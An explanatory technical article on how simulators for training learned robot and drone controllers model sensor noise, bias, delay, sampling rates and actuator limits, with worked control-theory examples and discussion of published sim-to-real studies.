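# Sensor noise, bias, delay and actuator limits in simulators that train learned controllers

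## What lies between a controller and its machine, and what do simulators leave out?

A walking robot stays upright because a controller reads its sensors and sends commands to its motors many times a second. Engineers traditionally derive such a controller from equations of motion. Over about the last ten years, many research groups have replaced it with a *policy*, a learned function (usually a neural network) that turns observations into commands. An *observation* consists of the sensor readings, or estimates made from them, that the policy receives at one control step.

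Learning to walk by trial and error on hardware is slow and breaks robots. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with someone there to reset it. A simulator can run many copies of the robot in parallel, faster than real time, and falls do no damage. Developers therefore train the policy in simulation and then move it to the robot, often without further training (*zero-shot transfer*). Performance usually drops after the move, and this drop is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

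Errors in simulated masses, friction and ground contact explain part of the gap between simulation and hardware, and the path between the policy and the machine explains another part. On hardware, measurements arrive late and slightly wrong, and motors deliver a torque that differs from the one commanded. Many simulators treat that path as instant and exact.

### One control cycle

The simulator in Menlo's *Simulation Training Environment*, built for the walking humanoid Asimov, runs the policy 50 times a second, so each control step lasts 20 milliseconds. It advances the physics 200 times a second, which gives four physics steps per command.

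The cycle starts with the physical state, which includes the true joint angles, trunk tilt, and their velocities. The policy never has these true values. Encoders measure the joint angles, an inertial measurement unit (gyroscopes and accelerometers in one package) measures rotation rate and acceleration, and contact sensors detect when a foot touches the ground. Each reading contains error. *White noise* is random error that is independent from one sample to the next, so averaging several samples reduces it. A *bias* is a constant or drifting offset that persists from sample to sample, and averaging does not remove it.

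The readings then pass through a filter, or a larger program called a state estimator, which smooths them and combines them into quantities that no single sensor measures, such as the forward speed of the trunk. Smoothing reduces noise but adds delay, because an average over recent samples describes the recent past. The errors in the output are also correlated from one moment to the next, unlike white noise.

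The estimate then travels over a cable or a network to the computer that runs the policy. *Delay*, or latency, is the time from a physical event to its appearance in the observation, or from a command to its execution. *Jitter* is variation in the delay or the sampling interval from step to step. Sampling rate differs from delay, as *Observation History and Delay* illustrates in the documentation for mjlab, a framework for training robot policies. At 50 control steps a second, a sensor with a lag of two steps still supplies a new reading at every step, but each reading is 40 milliseconds old. A sensor with no lag that refreshes every second step supplies a current reading, then repeats it at the next step. A real camera usually has both a lag and a slower refresh rate. According to mjlab's developers, a common mistake is to set only the lag, so that the simulated camera still delivers 50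 different frames a second.

The policy now computes a command, perhaps a torque or a target angle for each joint, and the motor electronics drive the motors to match it. Supply voltage, current and heat limit the torque a motor can produce. This limit on the size of an actuator's output is called *saturation*. A *rate limit* restricts how fast the output can change. Even below both limits, the delivered torque lags behind the commanded torque because current takes time to build up in the motor winding. The torque then moves the leg, the state changes, and the next cycle begins. The order of events is the same on a drone, where the motor has to change the propeller's speed before the thrust changes, and on an aircraft, where a hydraulic or electric actuator moves a control surface at up to some maximum speed.

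### How training uses a simplified simulator

Reinforcement learning is the usual training method. At each step the policy receives an observation and issues a command, the simulator advances the physics, and a formula written by the developers returns a number called the reward. For a walking robot the reward might rise with forward speed and fall with energy use and stumbles. Training adjusts the parameters of the network to increase the expected value of the sum

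r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, give the standard formal version, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. With a noisy or late observation, the policy no longer sees that state.

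The total reward does not distinguish a regularity of physics from an artefact of the program. If velocity readings in the simulator are exact, a policy that reacts violently to tiny velocity changes may score well. If torque appears the instant the policy commands it, braking at the last moment may be the best strategy. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe the learner as free to exploit the simulator and to overfit to features that do not occur in the real world. They cite Baker and colleagues (2020), whose simulated agents learned to exploit the physics engine for an unexpected advantage. They also cite Koos and colleagues (2010), who coined the term "reality gap" and hypothesised that the best-scoring solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. That is plausible, because optimisation selects for high scores and some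 high scores result from simulator errors that favour the policy.

Muratore and colleagues describe a statistical counterpart, which they call the simulation optimisation bias. A policy optimised on a finite set of simulated variants looks better on them than it will, on average, on a new variant from the same distribution. The bias shrinks in expectation as the number of variants grows, but this result applies only to targets from the same distribution. If every variant has zero delay, a robot with 40 milliseconds of delay lies outside that distribution, however many variants the training includes.

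Bao and colleagues write that simulators frequently idealise actuators as perfect torque sources, which often encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed and that become unstable on a physical robot. They expect training on noise-free state to cause similar brittleness. These are reviewers' judgements, and they do not quantify the effects. Muratore and colleagues trace the concern to Brooks, who warned about idealised models of sensing and actuation in 1992.

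### Ideal sensors as the default

A developer can end up with ideal sensors simply by keeping a simulator's defaults. *Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a documentation page for the robot-simulation toolkit robosuite, describes the default sensors in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used for robot learning, as "deterministic and delay-free", and calls this assumption often unrealistic. Robosuite, which runs on MuJoCo, adds a layer that passes the true value through a corrupting function and then a filter, and gives each sensor its own sampling rate and delay.

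Version 3.1.4 of MuJoCo, released in April 2024, removed the engine's built-in ability to add noise to sensors, but later versions added other imperfections. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog*, version 3.5.0, of February 2026, introduced arbitrary delays for sensors and actuators, along with sensors that update less often than the physics. Version 3.7.0 followed in April 2026 with a detailed model of a direct-current motor. All of these additions are optional. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, the buffer of past values behind the delays is used only for sensors and actuators with a positive number of stored samples. For the motor model, MuJoCo's *XML Reference* gives a default of zero for the limits on torque, on the rate of change of current and on how fast the setpoint may move, and zero disables each limit. The default lag in mjlab is also zero, which its documentation labels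 a "perfect sensor".

Such defaults are sensible because a deterministic simulation is easier to debug and reproduce, and no general-purpose engine could come with the correct delay for a particular robot. But MuJoCo now supports both delays and torque limits, so if a MuJoCo-based study from 2026 lacks either one, somebody left a setting at zero.

Developers have two established ways to choose values for the setting. *System identification* estimates simulator parameters from measurements on the real machine. In the formulation of Bao and colleagues, engineers record how the robot responds to a set of test motions, then search for the parameters, and optionally a system delay, that bring the simulated response closest to the recording. A penalty keeps the estimates near the initial guesses. *Domain randomisation* draws the parameters from a range during training, so that the policy must cope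 with all of them. Training then maximises the expected return averaged over that range. Most implementations draw new values once per episode (one simulated run from start to finish), a convention that, according to Muratore and colleagues, lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. The two methods can be combined by using the uncertainty estimates from identification to set the range.

### Why a late correction can make an error worse

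People adjusting an unfamiliar shower often overcorrect because each correction suits the temperature at the tap some seconds earlier. When the water is cold, they turn the tap towards hot, feel no change, and turn it further before the hot water arrives all at once.

The same thing happens to a robot that sways. Suppose the trunk rocks forward and back twice a second and the controller pushes against the lean it measures. With a fresh measurement the push opposes the motion. With a measurement 250 milliseconds old, half a period has passed, the trunk leans the other way, and the push drives it further over. Control engineers express this lateness as an angle, the *phase lag*, where 360 degrees (2π radians) is one full period:

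phase lag = frequency × delay

with the frequency in radians per second, the delay in seconds and the lag in radians. A fixed delay therefore hurts fast motions more than slow ones. Forty milliseconds cost a two-hertz sway about 29 degrees and a ten-hertz vibration 144 degrees.

The loop's stability also depends on how strongly it reacts. When a small oscillation passes once round the loop, through sensor, policy, motor and body, the loop gain is the ratio of its size on return to its size at the start. This gain varies with frequency, and the *crossover frequency* is where it equals one. If the total phase lag there reaches 180 degrees, the correction comes back at full size in the wrong direction, and the oscillation sustains itself. Masses, motors and filters contribute some of this lag even without any pure delay.

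Three margins state how far a stable loop is from that point. The *gain margin* is the smallest factor by which the loop gain must change to make the loop unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra phase lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable, and the *delay margin* is the extra delay it can take. A delay leaves the loop gain unchanged and adds phase lag in proportion to frequency, so the last two have a simple relation:

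delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency

Mirkin's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* shows that the phase margin alone doesn't determine how much added delay a loop can tolerate. In its example, two loops have the same phase margin of 135 degrees, but the one with its crossover at 0.1 radians per second tolerates 23.6 seconds of added delay, while the one with its crossover at 10 radians per second tolerates 0.236 seconds.

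A controller that reacts more strongly to errors usually has a higher crossover, which can make it less tolerant of delay. The course notes *Stability margins* analyze a loop with a crossover near 0.8 radians per second and a phase margin of about 45 degrees, which gives a delay margin of about one second. The notes show that raising the gain by a factor of 3.16 increases the crossover and reduces the phase margin. The same equations then give a crossover of about 1.6 radians per second, a phase margin of about 22 degrees and a delay margin of roughly 0.24 seconds, about three quarters less than before. A simulator without delay would not reveal this reduction.

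The formula assumes that the loop is stable without delay, that it has a single crossover frequency, and that its gain stays below one at very high frequencies. A loop with several crossovers can lose stability and regain it as the delay grows. One of Mirkin's examples is stable without delay, unstable with a delay of 1, stable again at 5 and unstable at 11. He also warns against relying too heavily on gain and phase margins, because a loop can have infinite values of both and still be very close to instability.

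These margins are exact only for linear loops, in which doubling the error doubles the correction. A neural policy can react sharply in one posture and hardly at all in another, a saturated motor stops responding to larger commands, and a walking robot's dynamics change whenever a foot lands. An engineer can linearise the loop around one operating point and compute margins there, but those margins describe only small motions near that point. They help identify which changes are dangerous for a neural policy, but engineers have to find its actual tolerance by adding delay in tests until the controller fails.

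## How are sensor noise and bias simulated, and what do errors in them do?

The standard model of an imperfect sensor has three terms:

reading = true value + bias + white noise

Simulators usually draw the white noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ. Developers can leave the bias at zero, use the same constant in every episode, draw a new constant at the start of each episode, or let the bias drift during the episode. Drift is usually a *random walk*, in which the simulator adds a small random increment to the bias at each step.

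Kulkarni, Rehberg and Alexis (2025), in *Aerial Gym Simulator*, write this model out for the inertial measurement unit of a simulated drone. For the gyroscope at time step t:

measured rateₜ = true rateₜ + bₜ + nₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + zₜ

Here b is the bias, and n and z are independent Gaussian random numbers with zero mean and separate standard deviations. The same two equations model the accelerometer. If z is always zero, the bias stays at its starting value. If that value is also zero, only white noise remains. One short program can therefore implement all four treatments.

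Aerial Gym includes measured noise and drift settings for two commercial sensors, the VectorNav VN-100 and the Bosch BMI085. It can also tilt the simulated sensor by a random angle relative to the drone, a mounting error that the three terms do not include. Policies trained in this simulator flew real drones without further training, but they received position, orientation and velocity from a state estimator or a motion-capture system, so those flights do not test the sensor equations.

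*FlightGoggles* (Guerra, Tal and colleagues, 2019), an earlier drone simulator, has the same structure in continuous time, with the bias modelled as Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. Its noise and bias settings come from experimental data and so include the effects of the vehicle's vibration, which data-sheet values omit. In *Imperative MPC* (He, Qiu and Geng, 2025), the values for the simulated drone's initial bias, random walk and bias instability (a slow wander of the offset) come from the documentation of an Epson sensor. A controller trained on data-sheet values may meet more noise in flight than in simulation.

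The starting value of a drifting bias matters because drift can add very little bias during a short training episode. Suppose the bias starts at zero and typically reaches 0.001 degrees per second after one second. A random walk spreads with the square root of time, so the bias is around 0.003 deg/s after ten seconds and 0.05 deg/s after 2,500 seconds. If training episodes last ten seconds, the policy is trained with practically no bias, even though drift is switched on in the simulator. A developer can avoid this by also drawing the starting value at random.

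### Rescaling noise with the time step

Manufacturers usually quote gyroscope noise as a density, for example 0.01 degrees per second per square root of a hertz (deg/s/√Hz). The simulator needs a standard deviation per sample, and that depends on how often it samples:

σ = noise density × √(sampling frequency)

At 200 samples a second, 0.01 × √200 gives 0.14 deg/s. At 1,000 samples a second the same sensor needs 0.32 deg/s.

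σ has to change with the sampling rate because averaging four independent samples halves the standard deviation. If a simulator samples four times as often with the same σ, an average over any fixed interval contains four times as many independent errors and is half as noisy. The physical sensor has not improved, so σ has to double to compensate. The rule also holds at lower rates, so if the real robot averages 200 readings a second down to 50 before passing them to the policy, each averaged reading has a σ of 0.07 deg/s, which is what the formula gives for 50 hertz.

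Guerra and colleagues write the rule as a variance of W/Δt, where W is the strength of the noise and Δt is the time step. They apply it to random forces on the drone and to the noise that drives the bias. Each increment of a random walk is that driving noise multiplied by Δt, so its standard deviation instead shrinks with the square root of the time step. The drift model in Chrono, a vehicle simulator, contains this square-root factor, according to *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors* (Mahajan, Unjhawala and colleagues, 2024). A developer who shortens the time step without changing either standard deviation therefore gets too little white noise and too much drift.

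### What happens when the robot adds up its readings

An estimator obtains an angle from gyroscope readings by adding up rate × time. Over 60 seconds with no other sensor to correct it, a constant bias of 0.5 deg/s adds 0.5 × 60 = 30 degrees of error. White noise of 0.01 deg/s/√Hz adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √60, or about 0.08 degrees, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel.

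The gap widens with time, and after ten minutes the bias has produced 300 degrees of error and the white noise about 0.24 degrees. A drifting bias causes little error at first, but its error grows faster than either of these, in proportion to time to the power 1.5. The random walk described above, which drifts by 0.001 deg/s in the first second, gives about 0.27 degrees of error after one minute and 8.5 degrees after ten.

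Real estimators limit the error with a second sensor, the accelerometer. It measures which way is down, so the estimator can use it to correct tilt but not compass heading. The accelerometer has its own bias, and an offset of 0.1 m/s² shifts the apparent down direction by about 0.6 degrees.

Noise matters more than constant bias when velocity is estimated from successive position readings. The humanoid in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) needs such an estimate because its low-cost motors do not report joint velocity. Subtracting successive joint angles cancels a constant offset in the sensor, but white noise remains, and dividing by a short time step magnifies it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 radians and the sensor is read 50 times a second, the velocity estimate has an error of about 0.07 radians per second. The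 researchers used the same calculation in their simulator instead of the true joint velocity, so the policy trains on the kind of estimate it will receive on the robot.

### A bias that stays the same throughout training

Modelling a sensor bias with the wrong constant can be worse than leaving it out. Suppose the tilt sensor of a simulated robot reads 2 degrees too high in every episode. The reward depends on the true state, so the policy learns to treat a reading of 2 degrees as upright, and nothing in training rewards a more general strategy. If the sensor on the real robot reads 1 degree too low, the policy still steers towards a reading of 2 degrees and the robot leans by 3 degrees. With a policy trained without bias, it would have leaned by 1 degree.

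Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025) compared a constant offset with a changing one in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations*. They used reinforcement learning to point the antenna of a simulated 25-kilogram satellite to within 10 degrees of a target. They trained a separate policy for each type of error and tested each from six starting states.

In one experiment, the attitude sensor was misaligned by the same 15, 18 and 21 degrees about its three axes in every episode, and the torques were noisy. The policy held the antenna within the 10-degree limit for 98.4 percent of the test time, compared with 98.2 percent for a policy trained and tested without any errors. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy as working out the misalignment during the task. Since the misalignment never changed, a simpler explanation is that the policy learned a fixed correction during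 training. A test with a different misalignment would distinguish the two explanations.

With white gyroscope noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 deg/s, the policy still kept the antenna within the limit 98.6 percent of the time. When the simulator instead drew a new constant bias for each episode, with the same standard deviation, the policy could not control the satellite. Policies trained with a different learning algorithm or an older reward formula also failed with this bias.

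Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to training on too few values of the bias. The noise changes at every step, so training covers its whole distribution, but each episode supplies just one value of the bias. That may be part of the cause. Another likely cause is that a single gyroscope reading is not enough to separate bias from rotation. To tell them apart, a controller has to compare the measured rate with the actual change in attitude over time. Zhang and colleagues used a plain feed-forward network, which has no memory unless the designer supplies past observations as inputs. Without those inputs, more episodes would not give the network the missing information.

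The bias itself wasn't too large to handle. Consider a simple linear controller whose torque opposes both the pointing error and the measured rate. With a biased gyroscope it comes to rest at a pointing error of

(rate gain / angle gain) × bias

A bias of 0.1 deg/s would cause an error of 10 degrees only if that ratio were 100 seconds, which would make the controller very sluggish for a satellite that can accelerate at about 5 deg/s². An ordinary controller with an accurate attitude reading should therefore cope with the bias, so the failure comes from what these policies learned.

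Zhang and colleagues also simulated a drifting bias as a random walk at three strengths. Over a test of 2,500 seconds, the walks typically reach 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 deg/s, and the policy coped only with the weakest. It failed with the middle one, although that drift's typical final size is only half that of the white noise that a policy tolerated. These results come from simulations with one policy per error type, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other training runs.

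### A noise level that stays the same throughout training

A policy that receives noisy readings has to settle how strongly to react to each one. The *Kalman filter*, a standard state estimator, makes that choice explicit. It combines a prediction with each new reading, using a weight that depends on the assumed noise variance (the square of the standard deviation). In the simplest case the filter tracks a single number that takes a random step of variance 1 between readings. The best prediction is then the previous estimate, and the update is

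new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. If the readings have noise variance R, the variance M of the error just before each reading settles at the positive solution of M² − M − R = 0, and the best gain is K = M / (M + R). For R = 1 this gives M = 1.618 and K = 0.618.

Suppose the real sensor has a noise variance of 9. The best gain would be 0.282, which would leave an error variance of about 2.5 after each reading. With the old gain of 0.618, the error variance is about 4.2 because the estimate follows too much of the noise. The table compares three tunings, including the gain of 1 that suits a noise-free simulator.

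| Noise variance assumed in tuning | Gain | Error variance if the real noise variance is 1 | Error variance if the real noise variance is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0.282 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Overestimating the noise also makes estimates worse. A filter tuned for a noise variance of 9 reacts slowly to real changes, and when used with the better sensor, its error variance is twice what it could be.

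If a constant bias makes every reading too high by b, the estimate moves until it is also too high by b, and the gain only determines how long that takes. A controller that looks insensitive to a single bad reading may therefore still respond to a constant bias.

A neural policy is analogous to this filter but has no explicit gain. A network that receives only the current observation cannot average over time, though it can learn to react weakly to a noisy input. Training at one noise level still favours a strength of reaction suited to that level.

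*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) examines how learned policies respond to single and persistent sensor errors. The policies imitated human demonstrations of two manipulation tasks in the robosuite simulator, with Gaussian noise on the object's measured position. They learned to follow only a fraction of a change in the object reading and to infer the rest from the robot's own state, which indicates roughly where the object should be. But when an offset persisted through the task, its effect exceeded that fraction in all 15 policies that passed the study's preregistered checks, and 8 of them followed the offset completely. A plausible reason is that as the arm moves towards the wrong place, its own position begins to indicate that the object is there.

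### A drone with noisy and biased position readings

In *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) tested noise and bias separately and together, first in simulation and then on a small Crazyflie 2.1 quadcopter. The drone flies at constant height past obstacles to a target. Its policy receives the x and y distances to the target and to the nearest obstacle, and returns a velocity command. A run succeeds when the drone's true position comes within 10 centimetres of the target.

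The researchers trained three policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 5 million steps each. Policy 1 trained with perfect position readings, Policy 2 with white noise of σ = 0.1 metres, and Policy 3 with white noise of σ = 1.0 metre. None of the training readings included bias. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes in each simulated test setting.

Policy 1 succeeded about 60 percent of the time with perfect readings, but almost never at σ = 2 metres. Policy 2 started at about 72 percent, peaked at 76 percent at σ = 0.5 metres, and still reached 56 percent at 3 metres. Policy 3 almost never succeeded with perfect readings. Its success rate jumped to about 50 percent once σ reached 0.3 metres, then declined slowly. So a policy trained with heavy noise failed when the sensor was better than the one it trained with. The mis-tuned Kalman filter in the table also does worse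 than it should with a good sensor, but only mildly, so that example gives no reason to expect a collapse. Each noise level had only one training run, so some of the difference between the policies may be luck.

Joshi and colleagues then filtered the position reading before it reached the policy, using either a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, or a Kalman filter. At σ = 3 metres, either filter raised the success rate of Policy 1 from near zero to about 30 percent. With a filter, Policy 2 succeeded about 70 percent of the time across the whole range of noise. Neither filter helped any policy against pure bias. Policy 1 failed completely at a bias of about 0.16 metres, while Policy 2's performance held steady up to 0.11 metres and then dropped sharply.

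Surprisingly, adding white noise to a biased measurement raised the success rates of both policies. At a bias of 0.12 metres, noise of 0.1 metres raised Policy 2's success rate from 35 percent to over 70 percent. At a larger bias, noise of 1.2 metres raised Policy 1's from zero to over 40 percent. The paper's text gives that larger bias as 2.0 metres and places Policy 2's drop-off at 1.2 metres, but the figures' axes run only from 0 to 0.3 metres, so both numbers look like tenfold errors for 0.20 and 0.12.

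For the real flights, a motion-capture system measured the drone's position precisely, and software added the errors before the policy received it. The experiment therefore combines real flight dynamics with artificial sensor errors. Joshi and colleagues flew Policies 1 and 2 five times in each setting:

| Bias (m) | σ of added noise (m) | Filter | Policy 1, successes | Policy 2, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
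| 0 | 0.1 | none | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | low-pass | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | Kalman | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | none | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | none | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 | none | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A bias of 15 centimetres made every flight fail, and adding noise with a σ more than five times as large made every flight succeed. With only five flights per setting, five successes are compatible with a true success rate of little more than half. But if the noise made no difference, a split as clean as five failures against five successes would occur less than once in 100 such experiments. The smaller differences are less reliable. Policy 1 oddly did worse with slight noise and no bias (2 successes out of 5) than with a bias and heavy noise (5 out of 5), but that difference could easily be chance.

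Joshi and colleagues attribute the recovery to the policies' robustness to unbiased noise, but they do not explain how that robustness would cancel a bias. The definition of success may partly explain it. The bias applies to both x and y, so a drone whose readings place it at the target is actually about 21 centimetres away, outside the 10-centimetre circle. Noisy readings make it jitter around that point, which could carry it into the circle, and the run counts as a success as soon as it enters. If so, adding noise would not help a drone that has to stay at the target. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in simulation Policy 2 coped with a bias of 11 centimetres, which should have left it 16 centimetres from the target. Recording where the drone goes after it first enters the circle would be an easy way to test this explanation.

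### How closely do simulated sensors match real ones?

A simulated error can have the right size but the wrong pattern over time. Mahajan and colleagues measured how much this pattern matters for GPS and inertial sensors. They argue that comparing raw readings is not very informative, because a robot uses the readings only after an estimator has processed them. So they ran real and simulated readings through the same widely used software package, which estimates velocity by combining data from both sensors, and compared the errors in its output.

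They drove a one-sixth-scale vehicle through 40 real tests, 30 of them on grass, in straight lines, half-sine curves and circles. For each run they calculated the size of the velocity error and how noise-like the velocity signal was compared with the true velocity. Their score averages the distances between the real and simulated distributions of these two quantities, so a score of zero means the distributions match exactly.

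The standard model, white noise plus a drifting bias, worked well for the inertial sensor. When the researchers simulated the inertial readings this way and kept the real GPS readings, the score was 0.021 (lower is better). GPS was harder to simulate. White noise on the position gave the worst score, 0.155. A random walk with a pull back towards zero scored 0.043, with the position error limited to 6 centimetres based on measurements taken while the vehicle stood still. Simulating no position error at all gave the best score of the GPS models, 0.039. The real receiver was accurate to about 3 centimetres, so that ranking probably would not hold for an ordinary GPS receiver with errors of metres.

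White noise scored poorly partly because of the uncertainty that the simulator reported with each position. In the worst case, the simulator reported a variance of zero, so the estimator treated a noisy reading as exact, as in the first row of the Kalman table. With a realistic variance, the same white noise scored 0.063. The paper's text calls this an eightfold improvement, but the two scores differ by a factor of about 2.5. The same mismatch between reported variance and actual noise can affect a learned policy if its observations come from an estimator, because the estimator's settings determine how much of each sensor error reaches the policy. Mahajan and colleagues did not measure how the sensor models affect a policy's performance.

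Bao and colleagues list features of real sensors that even a well-chosen bias and noise level leave out: rounding to discrete values, noise that is correlated over time, and occasional missing readings. They recommend training on the kind of estimates the robot will produce, and matching details such as units and the start-up behaviour of filters. *HuB* (2025), a study of extreme balancing on a humanoid, criticises the common practice of adding independent uniform noise to each observation. Errors from a real inertial sensor persist over time, and several observations depend on the same orientation estimate, so their errors occur together. Its simulator adds a time-correlated error to the orientation and calculates all the other observations from the result.

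If a simulator gives each of a balancing robot's observations its own independent error, agreement between several readings is good evidence that the robot is tilting, and a policy can learn to rely on it. On hardware, the readings may agree because they share the same faulty orientation estimate, and the policy would then correct a tilt that does not exist.

### Bias on walking robots

Recent work on humanoid hardware routinely includes sensor bias in training. The simulator in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* adds random offsets of up to 0.01 radians to the joint angles, 0.1 m/s² to the accelerometers and 0.005 radians per second to the gyroscopes. The largest gyroscope offset, 0.29 degrees per second, adds up to an error of 17 degrees after a minute of uncorrected integration. The simulator also clips the acceleration readings at the real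 sensor's limit, an error that adding bias or noise can't reproduce.

*ECO* (2026), which trained a humanoid to walk with less energy, lists sensor noise and bias among the factors that critically affected transfer to the robot. The joint velocities were noisy, and the orientation angles drifted when the robot was reset. The researchers matched the size of the simulated noise and biases to hardware measurements. They also found that stiff ankle control made the robot unstable when its feet touched the ground. They attributed this to sensor noise and reduced the ankle gains. A high gain turns white noise into large motor commands, although the noise does not change the stability margins of a linear loop.

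Both studies varied several other things along with the offsets during training, including the robot's mass and the ground friction in the foot-sensor study. The robot's ability to walk after this training therefore isn't enough to determine how much the simulated bias contributed. Measuring that would require training two policies, identical except that only one trains with bias, and running both on the same robot while changing the sensor offset by known amounts. The Crazyflie flights included such offset changes, made in software, but neither policy had trained with bias.

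## How are delay and sampling rate represented in training?

The control cycle has five sources of delay: sensing (including any filtering), transmission, the wait for the next control step, computation and actuation. The wait occurs because the policy reads its inputs only at set times.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to trot and gallop in simulation, then ran the policies on the real robot. A microcontroller on the robot collects the sensor readings and passes them to a more powerful computer, which runs the policy and returns the commands. That computer has no real-time operating system, so the control rate varies between about 150 and 200 steps a second. To measure the latency, the researchers sent a motor a pulse lasting one time step and timed how long the movement took to show up in the readings. This gives the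 total round-trip delay, but not how much each of the five sources contributes.

### How quickly a delay margin runs out

A control loop with a crossover frequency of 20 radians per second and a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) has a delay margin of 0.785 / 20 = 0.039 seconds.

If the policy issues 20 commands a second, each command stays in force for 50 milliseconds and is 25 milliseconds old on average. At the crossover frequency, holding commands this long has nearly the same effect as a pure delay of 25 milliseconds, so only 14 milliseconds remain for sensing, transmission, computation and actuation combined. At 50 commands a second, the hold adds about 10 milliseconds of delay and leaves 29.

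The age of a held command and the wait for the next control step are the same delay measured from opposite ends. A simulator that runs the policy at the robot's control rate and holds each command between steps already includes this delay, so adding half a control step to the simulated latency would count it twice.

Tan and colleagues used the Bullet physics engine, which includes none of the other four sources. They write that this omission makes a feedback controller's region of stability much larger in simulation than on hardware.

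### Buffers, time stamps and interpolation

The simplest way to add delay is a buffer of whole control steps. The simulator stores each new observation and gives the policy the one from two or three steps earlier. A second buffer can delay the commands. At 50 control steps a second, such a buffer can only represent delays in multiples of 20 milliseconds.

*Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) rounds fractional delays up to the next whole step. This is correct for a sensor that takes its readings at the control steps. With 20-millisecond steps, a reading that needs 21 milliseconds to arrive just misses the next step, so the policy receives it 40 milliseconds after capture. But if the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second on its own clock, the newest available reading is always about 21 milliseconds old, and rounding up would nearly double the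 delay.

Tan and colleagues simulate delays that include fractions of a step by keeping a time-stamped history of observations. When the policy needs an observation at time t, the simulator interpolates linearly between the two stored observations on either side of t − latency. *DeepWalk* (Rodriguez and Behnke, 2021) adopted this method for a walking humanoid with 40 control steps a second, or one every 25 milliseconds. The real robot's latency was 8 milliseconds, so the simulator mixes 68 percent of the newest observation with 32 percent of the one before it.

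Interpolation introduces small errors. Suppose a foot hits the ground 5 milliseconds before a control step and the latency is 8 milliseconds. A real sensor reading used at that step would predate the impact, but the interpolated reading includes 68 percent of the impact's effect. Interpolation also reduces noise. Halfway between two readings with independent errors, the standard deviation of the noise is about 30 percent lower, so a simulator should add white noise after interpolating. Storing readings at every physics step reduces both errors. In *DeepWalk*, Rodriguez and Behnke stored observations only at the policy's rate, although the physics ran 1,000 times a second. A history at the physics rate would have contained the reading from exactly 8 milliseconds earlier.

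Developers also have to decide how often to draw a new delay. Rodriguez and Behnke drew one between 0 and 50 milliseconds at the start of each episode and held it constant, which exposes the policy to many delays but no jitter. Drawing a new delay for every message produces jitter, but a later message can then arrive before an earlier one, and the simulator needs a rule for that case. Ramstedt and colleagues keep the most recently captured observation and discard older ones that arrive after it.

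If the controller always uses the newest observation that has arrived, the delay it experiences is shorter than the average sampled delay. For example, when each observation's delay is drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 20 steps, the draws average 10.5 steps, but the newest available observation is only 5.3 steps old on average, because newer observations can overtake delayed ones. On a real network, slow messages may come in bursts, which makes overtaking less helpful. A simulator with independent draws then gives the controller fresher observations than the real network would.

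Ramstedt and colleagues recorded WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot and sampled from them in simulation. Some messages took as long as a second, but with control steps of 20 milliseconds, newer messages almost always overtook any that took longer than 80 milliseconds. The researchers could therefore cap the delay without a visible loss of performance.

### Sensors that run on different clocks

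A simulator can handle sensors with different rates and delays by labelling each reading with the time it becomes available, which is its capture time plus its delay. At each control step, the policy receives the newest available reading from every sensor. For example, a 10-hertz satellite-positioning receiver supplies a 50-hertz policy with positions that are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds old in turn, plus the receiver's delay.

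A measurement's age can also vary irregularly when the sensor runs faster than the policy. *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) describes a table-tennis robot whose cameras deliver 125 frames a second to a policy that runs at 75 hertz. If the policy took the latest frame, and both clocks started together, the frame's age would cycle through 0, 5.3 and 2.7 milliseconds. The robot's software avoids this by interpolating the ball's position to 75 hertz.

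The robot is an industrial arm mounted on a pair of linear axes, and each part has its own delay. The researchers measured these delays and modelled each as a Gaussian distribution:

| Component | Mean latency (ms) | Listed spread | Mean latency in control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball position | 40 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| Arm position readings | 29 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Linear-axis position readings | 33 | 9 | 2.5 |
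| Arm commands | 71 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Linear-axis commands | 64.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

On average, 111 milliseconds pass between a movement of the ball and the arm's response. A ball travelling at 6 metres per second, well within the recorded range, covers 67 centimetres in that time. In the experiments, transfer to the real robot failed completely without simulated latency.

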